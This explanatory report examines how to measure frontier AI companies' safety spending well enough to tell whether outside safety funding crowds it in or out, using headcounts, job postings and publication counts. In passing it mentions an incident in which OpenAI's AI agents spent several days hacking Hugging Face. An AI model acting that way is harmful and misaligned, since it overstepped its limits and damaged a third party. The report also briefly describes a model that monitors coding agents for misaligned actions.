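# Measuring frontier AI companies' safety investment well enough to detect crowding effects

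## What a crowding effect is and what would have to be measured

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to keep them from doing serious harm. Much of it happens inside frontier companies, the firms that develop the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Foundations, governments and universities pay for the rest, which is called outside research. A funder who spends another dollar on outside research would like to know how much total spending on safety research rises. It rises by exactly one dollar only if the companies don't change their own spending in response, but they may spend less or more. Economists have long asked the same question about public research subsidies in other industries.

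What the funder needs to know about is company safety effort: the staff time, computing and money that a company puts into making its AI safe. Crowding out is a fall in company safety effort that more outside research causes. Crowding in is a rise with the same cause. If we value the effort at what it costs the company, a single number, the response r, covers both:

r = change in company safety effort ÷ change in outside research

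Each extra outside dollar then raises the total by 1 + r dollars, so a foundation that adds $10 million raises it by $10 million × (1 + r).

| r | Company safety effort | Total safety research | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | falls by $10 million | does not change | full crowding out |
| −0.5 | falls by $5 million | rises by $5 million | partial crowding out |
| 0 | does not change | rises by $10 million | no response |
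| +0.5 | rises by $5 million | rises by $15 million | crowding in |

The value of r can fall below −1, in which case the grant would shrink total spending. It also measures only spending, and a dollar may buy quite different amounts of safety at a university and at a frontier company.

The "change" in company safety effort is measured against what the company would have done without the extra outside money, which nobody observes. Comparing this year with last year doesn't solve this problem, because the same events can affect both company effort and outside funding. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of outside research, explains its expansion partly by rapid progress in AI and revenue growth at the frontier companies in its September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Either of these could also raise the companies' own safety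 budgets, in which case company effort and outside research would rise together even if neither affected the other.

### Why the response could have either sign

The argument for crowding out starts from commercial self-interest. A forum post of September 2026, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, models companies as paying for safety because it protects their brand and wards off lawsuits and regulation. They keep paying until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities, meaning work that makes their AI systems more powerful. If outsiders supply work that a company would have bought anyway, the company stops paying for safety sooner.

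The post makes this prediction in words, but it can also be written as an equation. Let T be the amount of useful safety work at which the company stops spending, X the amount of outside research, and s the fraction of each outside dollar that pays for work the company can use in place of its own. The company then spends T − sX. If T stays fixed, r = −s. For work that companies need commercially, such as training models not to take harmful actions, s would be close to 1. The post predicts far less substitution for ambitious alignment research that does little for a company's present business, so s would be close to 0 there.

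But T can also change. In general r = −s + t, where t is the change in T caused by one more outside dollar. The same post gives a reason for t to be negative. It compares safety effort to a thermostat, because visible accidents raise awareness of risk, awareness raises effort, and effort reduces accidents. Its main example is an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The post argues that companies had much stronger reasons to invest in safety afterward. Outside research that prevented such an accident would also prevent the resulting rise in awareness. Outside research that demonstrates a danger nobody had noticed could instead raise T, since customers and regulators would come to expect more.

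The argument for crowding in depends on companies building on outside work. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, by a fund that makes grants in the field, points to methods that academics and small nonprofits explored first and industry labs later adopted. It adds that the big labs hire established researchers and do little to train newcomers. The best-known training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. If a shortage of trained people limits the size of a company's safety team, funding training should make the team bigger.

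OpenAI has funded independent research based on a version of this view. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant in February 2026, the company argues that frontier labs are best placed to do work that needs their models and large amounts of computing, while independent researchers are better placed to test conceptual and theoretical ideas. In the notation above, this amounts to claiming that s is small.

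Two mechanisms that people cite for crowding in could also work in the opposite direction. The first is productivity. An outside tool that halves the labour of checking a model lets a company run twice as many checks, or run the same checks with half the staff. The second is the market for researchers. Outside funding pays to train people the companies can hire, but it also pays for jobs that can draw away their existing staff. Coefficient Giving thinks many staff at frontier companies could have more impact by starting their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. When a safety researcher leaves for a grant-funded organisation and the company does not fill the post, the company's safety effort falls. If the company raises salaries to keep its researchers, its spending rises but the amount of research stays the same, so r measured in dollars can differ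 from r measured in working hours.

None of these sources measures a response. The forum post contains a model but no data, and the other arguments come from organisations that give or receive the money in question. Still, the sources give good reason to think that r varies with the kind of research, and that a single figure for the whole field would average over very different cases.

### Level, share and mix

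People who debate whether a company "invests in safety" may mean any of three quantities: the level of safety spending, its share of the company's research, or its mix of topics. The level and the share can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company spends $100 million of its $1 billion research budget on safety one year, and $180 million of a $3 billion budget the next. Its safety spending has risen by 80%, while safety's share of research has fallen from 10% to 6%. The company can truthfully announce record safety spending even as a critic correctly says that safety is losing ground inside the company.

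A crowding claim is about the level of company safety spending, but in this example neither the rise in the level nor the fall in the share confirms or refutes it. Suppose outside research grew by $40 million between the two years, and that without this growth the company would have spent $200 million on safety in the second year instead of $180 million. Then r = (180 − 200) ÷ 40 = −0.5, meaning that half of the added outside money replaced company money, even though company spending reached a record that year. If the company would have spent $160 million without the growth, r would be +0.5, which is crowding in, but the company's accounts would be the same. The share is the right measure of whether safety is keeping pace with capabilities, which is a separate question.

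The mix of topics matters because a company can respond to outside funding by moving its own money between them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found that 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It found none on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another. If a foundation put $20 million into interpretability and a company responded by moving $20 million of its own from interpretability to research on those interaction risks, r would be −1 within interpretability but 0 for the company as a whole. An analyst who looked only at interpretability would report full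 crowding out, although the foundation might welcome the company's move into a neglected topic.

### What counts as safety

The level of safety investment depends on what counts as "safety", and people in the field disagree about that. Nearly everyone includes alignment research, which UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government.) Other candidates include safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, moderation of what ordinary users see, security against model theft, and policy staff.

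Published studies define safety research differently. Delaney and colleagues counted technical research that makes large-scale misuse or accidents unlikely. They excluded fixes to systems already in use, technical tools for governance such as protection against model theft, and efforts to make the rest of society more resilient to AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes bias, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and faults such as coding errors and hallucinations. By that definition, companies appear to neglect areas the narrower study did not cover, since only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes deployment problems.

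Safety work that also improves products is even harder to classify. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, as a safety technique. It also made chatbots far more useful, so every company that sells one has a commercial reason to fund it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that safety and capabilities research have no clear boundary, yet the category that contains this technique is the largest in their count. OpenAI describes much of the necessary safety work as tightly integrated with building and deploying models. Engineers who do such work may not be able to say which of their hours went to safety, and accountants would have to invent a rule for dividing them.

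The choice of boundary can change the estimate of r. Suppose grants for outside alignment research lead a company to move ten people from alignment to product moderation. Its safety effort has fallen on a narrow definition but has not changed on a broad one. In other cases, the broad definition could show more crowding out. According to the commercial argument, substitution should be greatest in work that companies need for their products, which only a broad definition includes. Two careful analysts could therefore study the same company and disagree about the sign of r. No definition resolves this, but it helps to state the boundary, keep it the same from year to year so that a change in definition is not mistaken for a change in safety effort, and compute r for both a narrow and a broad definition where possible.

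### How much outside money there is

Outside research has grown fast enough that any response from companies should by now involve large sums. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving puts its grants for technical AI safety in the strict sense at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

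Other funders add to this. The August 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that covers policy work as well as technical research, lists expected giving for 2026 that adds up to roughly $1.8 billion, compared with about $550 million for 2025. Many of its entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice. It lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving for 2025. That funder's total for the year is therefore $157 million, $351 million or $400 million, depending on what one includes, so the boundary problem affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

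Government programmes are much smaller. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, and UK AISI had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

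OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that £27 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Company grants like these can be mistaken for a crowding effect. If a company moved £5 million from its own alignment team to an outside fund, in-house research would fall by exactly as much as outside research rose. This would look like r = −1, even though the company was spending as much on safety as before. Counting company grants as company safety effort and subtracting them from the outside total corrects for this. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to classify. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects it to give $250 million in 2026. Its grants are legally outside money, but its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's.

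Funders also commit money before the research is done. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A company cannot use results from researchers Resolution has not yet hired, but it may lose staff to Resolution straight away.

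Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety in the strict sense rose by $111 million between 2024 and 2025. If r were −0.5 and companies responded as soon as the funder made its commitments, a test would have to detect that the companies had together spent about $55 million less on safety than they otherwise would have.

### Four questions for every proxy

Frontier companies do not publish their safety budgets, so anyone estimating r has to use a proxy, an observable number that stands in for company safety effort. The candidates are the size of safety teams, the number of papers they publish, pledges of computing power, grades on external scorecards, and figures from financial accounts or legal disclosures. The same four questions apply to each.

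1. Does it track effort? A count of staff, for instance, leaves out the computing that the staff use.
2. How noisy is it? Noise is movement in a proxy that has nothing to do with company safety effort, such as the jump in a team's size when a reorganisation merges it with another.
3. How easily can a company game it? Gaming means improving the proxy without a matching increase in effort. Giving existing engineers a new job title would do it.
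4. Would it move if outside research changed effort? Some proxies respond only after a year or more, and some are too coarse to register a cut of a few per cent.

The fourth question is easy to get wrong because of contamination, which occurs when outside research changes a proxy directly without changing the company's safety effort. For example, when a foundation funds a university group that writes papers with a company's staff, the company's publication count may rise even though the company has not increased its own safety effort.

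Some failures on these questions do more damage than others. A proxy that always misses the same half of a company's effort is still usable, because r depends on changes in effort, and the measured changes can be scaled up. Noise is more harmful, though data from more years and companies will average out some of it. Contamination remains even with more data, and because it moves with outside funding, it can make crowding out look like crowding in.

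## Safety-team headcount

A count of safety staff is a natural first proxy for a company's safety effort because staff are the part outsiders can see most easily. Safety researchers have public job titles, sign papers and make news when they resign, while outsiders can't see the company's computing and budgets. But counts for OpenAI made within two years of each other run from about 15 to about 200, and differences in what people counted could explain nearly all of that range.

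### How an outsider builds a count

Outside analysts have to decide which teams are safety teams, find their members, and convert the headcount into full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, or the same amount of time split among several part-timers. Many analysts then divide the FTE count by the company's total staff.

The choice of which teams to count affects a safety headcount most. Depending on the definition of "safety", the count may include all or none of the people who write the rules for a chatbot's behaviour, and the same is true of engineers who build content filters. At a large company, these groups can easily outnumber the researchers who study how to control future systems.

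People who count safety staff find names through staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, the author lists of papers and conversations with insiders. Author lists miss engineers who don't publish, and profiles go out of date. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Candela, OpenAI's head of preparedness (its work on catastrophic risks), had already spent three weeks as an intern on a healthcare team when he announced the move. Since even a senior official's move took weeks to become public, a junior engineer's may never be reported.

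The share of team members that a counter finds can also change from year to year. A counter who finds 80% of a 100-person team one year and 90% the next will report growth of 12.5%, even though the team has not grown.

Press coverage also biases headcount estimates downward, because it reports departures more often than ordinary hires. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported on three people who say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, though the company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* lists several safety leaders who have left since May 2024. Subtracting reported departures from an old staff list will show a decline at almost any company, including one whose safety teams are growing.

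Converting headcount to FTEs is mostly guesswork. After Candela's move, an OpenAI spokesperson said he would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity", which could mean an hour a month or two days a week. Counting each person once, by their main team, avoids this problem but exaggerates the effect of transfers. Suppose a 20-person safety team spends 60% of its time on safety. It contributes 12 FTEs, but the headcount is 20. If all 20 people then move to a product team and spend 40% of their time on safety, their contribution falls from 12 FTEs to 8, while the headcount falls from 20 to zero.

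A test for crowding needs only the number of safety staff, not their share of total staff. The share also depends on total headcount, which can change for unrelated reasons. Evans (2026) relayed a Financial Times report from March that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. If 200 employees worked on safety throughout, the safety share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. Total headcount is also uncertain. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in mid-July, still gives roughly 4,500 employees, although steady hiring towards the target would have brought the company to about 6,000. Either hiring had fallen far behind the plan or one of the figures was out of date.

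### What companies answer when asked

An alternative is to ask the companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveys leading AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*, a scorecard published about twice a year. It asks each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and give an approximate number of technical FTEs, counting each person only in their primary team. It also asks them to separate immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get round a model's restrictions, from longer-term research. The answers below come from the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions.

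| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | names teams, no number | names teams, no number |
| Anthropic | names teams, no number | names teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | question left blank | question left blank |
| Meta | no survey returned | names teams, no number |
| xAI | question left blank | no survey returned |
| Z.ai | "20~30" in three teams | "10+" in one team |

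Five companies returned the survey each time. Of those ten responses, only the two from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, contain a number.

Z.ai's two numbers also show that self-reported counts can be too vague to establish whether a company's safety staff grew, shrank or stayed the same. The apparent cut of half or more in about seven months could reflect a change in which teams were counted. The first answer covered an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team, while the second covered only a "Safety Center" that works on product safety. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of that work has little to do with safety. The "10+" figure also has no upper limit.

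A missing answer on headcount is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind publishes a good deal of safety research, so its missing answer is very unlikely to mean that it has no safety staff. xAI's might mean that it has almost none, since Future of Life Institute reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. An analyst who drops companies with missing answers, or fills the gaps with an average, would therefore err in different directions for different companies.

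OpenAI can evidently produce a figure. In May 2026, board member Zico Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there work on safety. FLI was still collecting evidence for its summer edition at the time, but OpenAI's answer in that edition lists eight subteams and projects without giving a total.

### From 16 people to 200

Kolter's figure is more than twelve times as large as a 2024 count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems able to do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. A former colleague knows who works on what, which no LinkedIn search can establish, and Goldman names ten people who had left. But Kokotajlo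 had quit in April, so for the later months he had to rely on what he could learn from outside. He also counted only work on long-term risks, and Goldman notes that other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of current models.

An independent count of the whole field in September 2025 gave 15 technical safety FTEs for OpenAI, 30 for Google DeepMind and 40 for Anthropic. The compiler estimated the number of full-time researchers from the companies' research agendas and publications rather than by listing individuals. When one reader found the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures surprisingly small, the compiler accepted that they could be too low, because the companies had been growing quickly and the many employees who spend only some of their time on safety could add up to a large effort.

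Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much larger count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), calling it "a rough estimate". According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those are the figures in Olson's total, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them, compared with 70 in the September 2025 count. Mentat also points out that the counting method is undisclosed and "safety" has no definition, so nobody can repeat the count next year and compare.

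*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an entry in the live trial coverage by Lopatto and Field, lists the groups Kolter described in his testimony: safety systems, which handles guardrails and evaluations; preparedness; alignment; model policy, which writes the company's specification of how models should behave; and other teams that carry out investigations. Olson's figure for OpenAI agrees with Kolter's, but this is weak confirmation because both may rely on the company's own way of counting.

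How much of the gap between 16 and 200 could come from definition alone? The ratio is 12.5, and it is the product of two unknown factors:

12.5 = growth in AGI-safety staff since August 2024 × breadth of the wider definition

If the AGI-safety group had not grown, the other 184 people would be working on guardrails, evaluations, policy and investigations. That is plausible for a company with products on OpenAI's scale, so the wider definition alone could explain the entire gap. If the group had tripled to 48, the wider definition would still account for a factor of about four. The September 2025 count of 15, which also used a narrow definition, suggests the group grew little, but it is too rough to be strong evidence.

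A chart combining the 2024 and 2026 figures would therefore show an enormous expansion that may never have happened. Kokotajlo's two numbers are more informative because he applied the same definition at both dates, and they show a fall of nearly half. They still don't show how OpenAI's total safety effort changed in 2024, since the company could have been hiring for guardrails while its long-term safety researchers left.

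### When a team disappears

Reorganisations cause some of the largest jumps in team-based counts. A small, well-documented case is OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which the company created in September 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and transferred its seven employees. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* cites a spokesperson who said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles but couldn't say where those roles were. A team-based count would show a loss of seven people, although by the company's account almost no effort was lost.

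The truth could lie anywhere between the two. People who join a product group may continue their research for a while, then gradually shift to work that meets the group's deadlines. A reporter who calls in the week of the change can't find out whether this will happen; someone would have to check on the same seven people a year later. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed on as "chief futurist" but had left OpenAI by August.

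The case also shows how easily someone counting safety staff can exclude the wrong people. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* calls Achiam the former head of OpenAI's "Alignment team". OpenAI has a separate group called Alignment, which Mia Glaese led and which the company lists in both of its answers to FLI. Someone relying on the news report alone might remove from the count a core research group that still existed.

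Sources sometimes disagree about whether a safety team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story but added that OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Neither side disputed that senior staff in other teams were now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. A count of Preparedness staff could drop to zero or stay the same, depending on which account the researcher accepts.

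Merging teams can push a count the other way. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chief Research Officer Mark Chen told staff that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Critics reply that a safety team inside a research department has less power to delay a product. The organisation chart no longer separates safety staff from research staff, so an outsider could count the whole department, only the groups with "safety" in their names, or some guessed fraction of everyone. FLI's summer index, published the same month, included an OpenAI answer that still named Johannes Heidecke as head of safety systems, although he was leaving as part of the reorganisation.

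OpenAI dominates these examples because reporters follow it closely, and other companies may reorganise as often with less publicity. Earlier, in 2023, OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness (*OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups*, 2023). Superalignment and a later team, AGI Readiness, no longer exist, though Kolter testified that other teams do some of that research. Any series based on team names would therefore break between 2023 and 2026, whereas one that follows named individuals could continue, but only for people whose work is visible from outside.

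### Job postings

Companies publish their vacancies, so counting job postings doesn't require finding employees' names. But a posting is evidence only that a company wants to hire, while headcount changes by the number of hires minus the number of departures.

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The analysis does not count safety roles separately. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing may lead to ten hires, one or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or not exist yet.

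The numbers are small. OpenAI had 21 openings related to its own chips. Denain and Hutcheson put these at 3% of the total, so the company was advertising roughly 700 roles, about 50 of them in research. If a fifth of the research roles were in safety, there would be about ten safety openings. When vacancies open independently, chance alone typically moves a count of ten by about three, or 30%, in either direction.

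Using shares instead of counts makes the measurement worse. When sales rose from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's openings, all other categories combined fell from 82% to 72%. If all the growth in openings had been in sales, a category with the same number of openings as the year before would have lost about 12% of its share.

Job labels are another source of error. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post, criticises the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety when some of them looked like policy lobbying or engineering support. Whoever sorts the postings has to decide again what counts as safety work, using only a few paragraphs of recruiting text.

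Job postings, unlike headcounts, can show that a company wants to hire but can't find suitable people. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from an earlier stage of the field, claims that OpenAI would gladly have hired more alignment researchers if there had been more good ones. A flat headcount at such a company reflects a shortage of good candidates, and open vacancies would distinguish this from a lack of interest in hiring. Postings can also change within weeks of a decision to expand or cut back.

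A rise or fall in postings, though, could reflect either crowding in or crowding out. Suppose a foundation funds a new research organisation that hires five people from a company's safety team, and the company advertises for replacements. The company's safety postings have risen by five while its safety effort has fallen, so the data would suggest crowding in when crowding out was taking place.

### Retitling, and work that nobody on staff does

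A company could raise its safety headcount by changing job titles. If OpenAI gave 40 engineers who already build content filters the title "safeguards researcher", a count that had excluded them would rise from 200 to 240, or 20%, with no additional work being done. An outsider who tracks individual employees might notice that 40 people had new titles without any new hires, but the change could not be detected from yearly totals alone.

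No public evidence shows that frontier companies do this. Most of them publish no safety headcount, so they have little reason to, but that would change if a regulator or a scorecard began to reward large safety teams. The same effect can occur without any intent to mislead, as the word "safety" comes to cover more kinds of work. For example, when FLI asked about technical safety research, Z.ai described a product-safety group, which the wording of the question allowed.

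Staff numbers also capture less and less of the safety effort as AI systems take over parts of the research. OpenAI told FLI in both editions that it has a project called Automating Alignment. It also described a system in which one of its strongest models reviews the conversations and actions of its staff's coding agents and alerts people to anything that looks misaligned. Human reviewers would need many hours to read the same material, but the AI reviewer uses computing power and isn't included in headcount.

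The effect on the proxy is easiest to see with invented numbers. Write safety spending as

E = wN + K

where N is the number of safety staff, w the cost of each, and K the spending on computing for safety, including AI systems that do safety work. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff at $1 million each and spends $50 million on computing. The next year it has 90 staff and spends $90 million on computing. Its safety spending has risen by 20%, from $150 million to $180 million, while its headcount has fallen by 10%.

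The share of effort that the headcount misses grows from a third to a half in a single year, so multiplying changes in headcount by a fixed factor won't give the change in total effort. Companies may also respond to outside research by changing K first, because moving computing between projects is quicker than dismissing researchers and draws no press coverage.

### How headcount does on the four questions

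Does it track effort? Only the part that consists of staff time, and that part is probably shrinking at the companies that automate fastest.

Headcounts from different sources can differ by a factor of ten or more, so they can't form a single series. A series from one source is much less noisy, but a transfer like that of the seven Mission Alignment staff still changes a total of 200 by 3.5%, which is as large as some of the responses one would hope to find.

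Gaming is cheap, for the reasons above, although the present silence of the companies gives more trouble than any inflated figure.

If outside research caused a large change in a company's safety effort, the change would eventually show up in headcount. A 5% cut at OpenAI would mean ten people, too few to detect in an estimate of "about 200". Outside funding could also inflate the count. In April 2026, OpenAI launched a fellowship that brings external researchers to the company for independent safety work. If a foundation paid for places like these, the fellows could appear on LinkedIn as company researchers and raise the count, even though the company had added little of its own. Outside funders also pay some of the people who do the counting. With more funding, they miss fewer names, which also looks like growth in company safety effort.

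Headcount is most useful for detecting a collapse in one clearly defined group, if someone who knows its members does the counting. Kokotajlo could see a fall from 30 to 16 under those conditions, but his count was approximate, so he could not have detected a fall from 30 to 28.

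## Counts of published safety research

Anyone can list a company's safety papers without asking the company, and researchers can usually redo an earlier count because most of the papers are still online. Headcounts have neither advantage. But one existing measure of published papers shows Anthropic's safety output growing while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's shrank, and another shows the reverse.

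### From research to a number

Whether a piece of safety research gets counted depends on decisions by several people. The researchers must decide that the work is worth writing up, and the company must allow them to release it. Someone picks a venue, which might be a conference, a preprint server, the company's main website or a team's own blog. The person counting must look there and judge that the work is about safety. The item usually counts as one, whether two people spent a month on it or thirty people spent a year.

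These steps can be written as an equation:

C = E × a × p × f × d

Here C is the count, E is the company's safety spending, and a is the number of papers its researchers write per dollar. The company releases a fraction p of those papers. The counter finds a fraction f of the released papers and classes a fraction d of the found papers as safety.

If a, p, f and d stayed constant, a 10% rise in spending would raise the count by 10%. But if the company also went from releasing 80% of its safety papers to releasing 70%, the count would be multiplied by 1.1 × 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.96. It would fall by about 4% even though spending on safety rose.

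Publication counts also lag behind the research. A paper that appears in March may report work that ended the previous autumn, so a cut in this year's research may not lower the count until next year.

### Four counts

The most detailed yearly series began as a spreadsheet that Zach Stein-Perlman made for AI Lab Watch, his project to assess AI companies' safety practices. He introduced it in *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* and later added entries up to July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) extends the list to 31 May 2026 and adds several companies. The list includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from AI that pursues the wrong goals. It excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations, and model cards (the documents that companies publish alongside a new model).

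| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other four companies, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, have no entries. Z.ai's zero doesn't mean that nobody there works on safety, since the company told FLI that it has a safety team of ten or more people.

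Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures the share of companies' publications that is about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He gave only the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded to one, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

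The largest of the four counts is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which uses the broad definition of safety described earlier. Its sample is 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. A keyword search removed about half of them, keeping only papers with a word such as "safety", "control", "testing" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract. A language model then rejected roughly two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178 papers, 383 of them from companies.

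The study by Delaney and colleagues is the oldest, and its 80 papers end in July 2024.

| Count | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | January 2023 – May 2026 | company research relevant to extreme risks | 114 items from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Finke | to 2025, from 2016 (OpenAI), 2021 (Anthropic) and 2023 (Google DeepMind) | items on company websites with titles that suggest safety | safety share falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind |
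| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | January 2020 – March 2025 | safety and reliability, including bias, privacy and policy | 1,178 papers, 383 from companies |
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 – July 2024 | technical research to make large-scale misuse or accidents unlikely | 80 papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

The four counts are not independent. Stein-Perlman built part of his list from the one by Delaney and colleagues, and FLI built on his. *Real-World Gaps* also took some of its Anthropic and OpenAI papers from Delaney and colleagues. A paper that Delaney and colleagues missed may be missing from three of the four counts, so agreement among those three would be weaker evidence than it looks.

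### Opposite directions

For all three leading companies, FLI's count for 2025 moved in the opposite direction to the trend that Finke found.

| Company | Safety items, 2024 to 2025 (FLI) | Trend in safety share (Finke) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | up from 11 to 20 | falling |
| OpenAI | down from 12 to 9 | rising |
| Google DeepMind | down from 11 to 9 | rising slightly |

Both could be right, because one is a number and the other is a share, and the two can move in different directions, as the level and share of spending can. Finke suggests that Anthropic's safety share may have fallen simply because the people who build products such as its programming tool, Claude Code, now publish more.

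Google DeepMind's total number of papers may have shrunk instead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found a steep fall in the company's papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024. FLI's count of Google DeepMind's safety papers fell by only 15% over the same period, from 13 to 11. If the company's other papers fell faster, safety's share would rise.

FLI's numbers are closer to what a crowding test requires, but they are small. At the pace of the first five months, the 2026 totals would be about 19 items for Anthropic, 12 for OpenAI and 17 for Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's count would nearly double after a two-year decline. The company's safety effort is unlikely to have grown that much, and a few papers timed for the same conference would be enough to produce the jump.

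### Closed years that change

Anthropic's count for 2023 is still changing, though it should have settled by now. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) lists 12 items for that year, while the summer edition, published seven months later, lists 7. Both editions list 11 for 2024. Anthropic's safety output therefore fell by 8% between 2023 and 2024 according to the winter figures, but rose by 57% according to the summer figures.

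The winter table also seems to contain clerical errors. Anthropic's yearly figures add up to 32 but its total is 34, and Google DeepMind's add up to 28 but its total is 30. OpenAI has a total of 19 but no yearly figures, while xAI has yearly figures of 2, 7 and 3 but a total of zero. OpenAI's yearly figures most likely ended up in xAI's column, since the 2 for 2023 matches OpenAI's figure in the summer edition, but they add up to 12 rather than 19. The totals probably came from a newer version of the list than the yearly figures. A researcher who copied the yearly rows without checking them would credit xAI with 12 safety papers that were probably OpenAI's.

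Another problem is that the people choosing the list's entries changed in 2025. Stein-Perlman described his selection as pickier than Delaney and colleagues' but inconsistent, and he called the spreadsheet "currently unreliable" when he released it. FLI's staff chose the entries from after July 2025. Anthropic's count nearly doubled that year. Some of that rise could come from more generous selection, but the yearly totals alone aren't enough to tell how much.

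Delaney and colleagues' study also has two totals. The study counts 80 papers, but a page on the website of their institute, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives 61 for the same companies and period. The 61 appears to be an early figure that nobody corrected on that page. That count has papers in eight research approaches and none in three, while the count of 80 has papers in nine and none in two. The correction therefore added papers in an approach that had seemed empty, and it raised the total by 31% without any change in what the companies had published.

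### What counters fail to find

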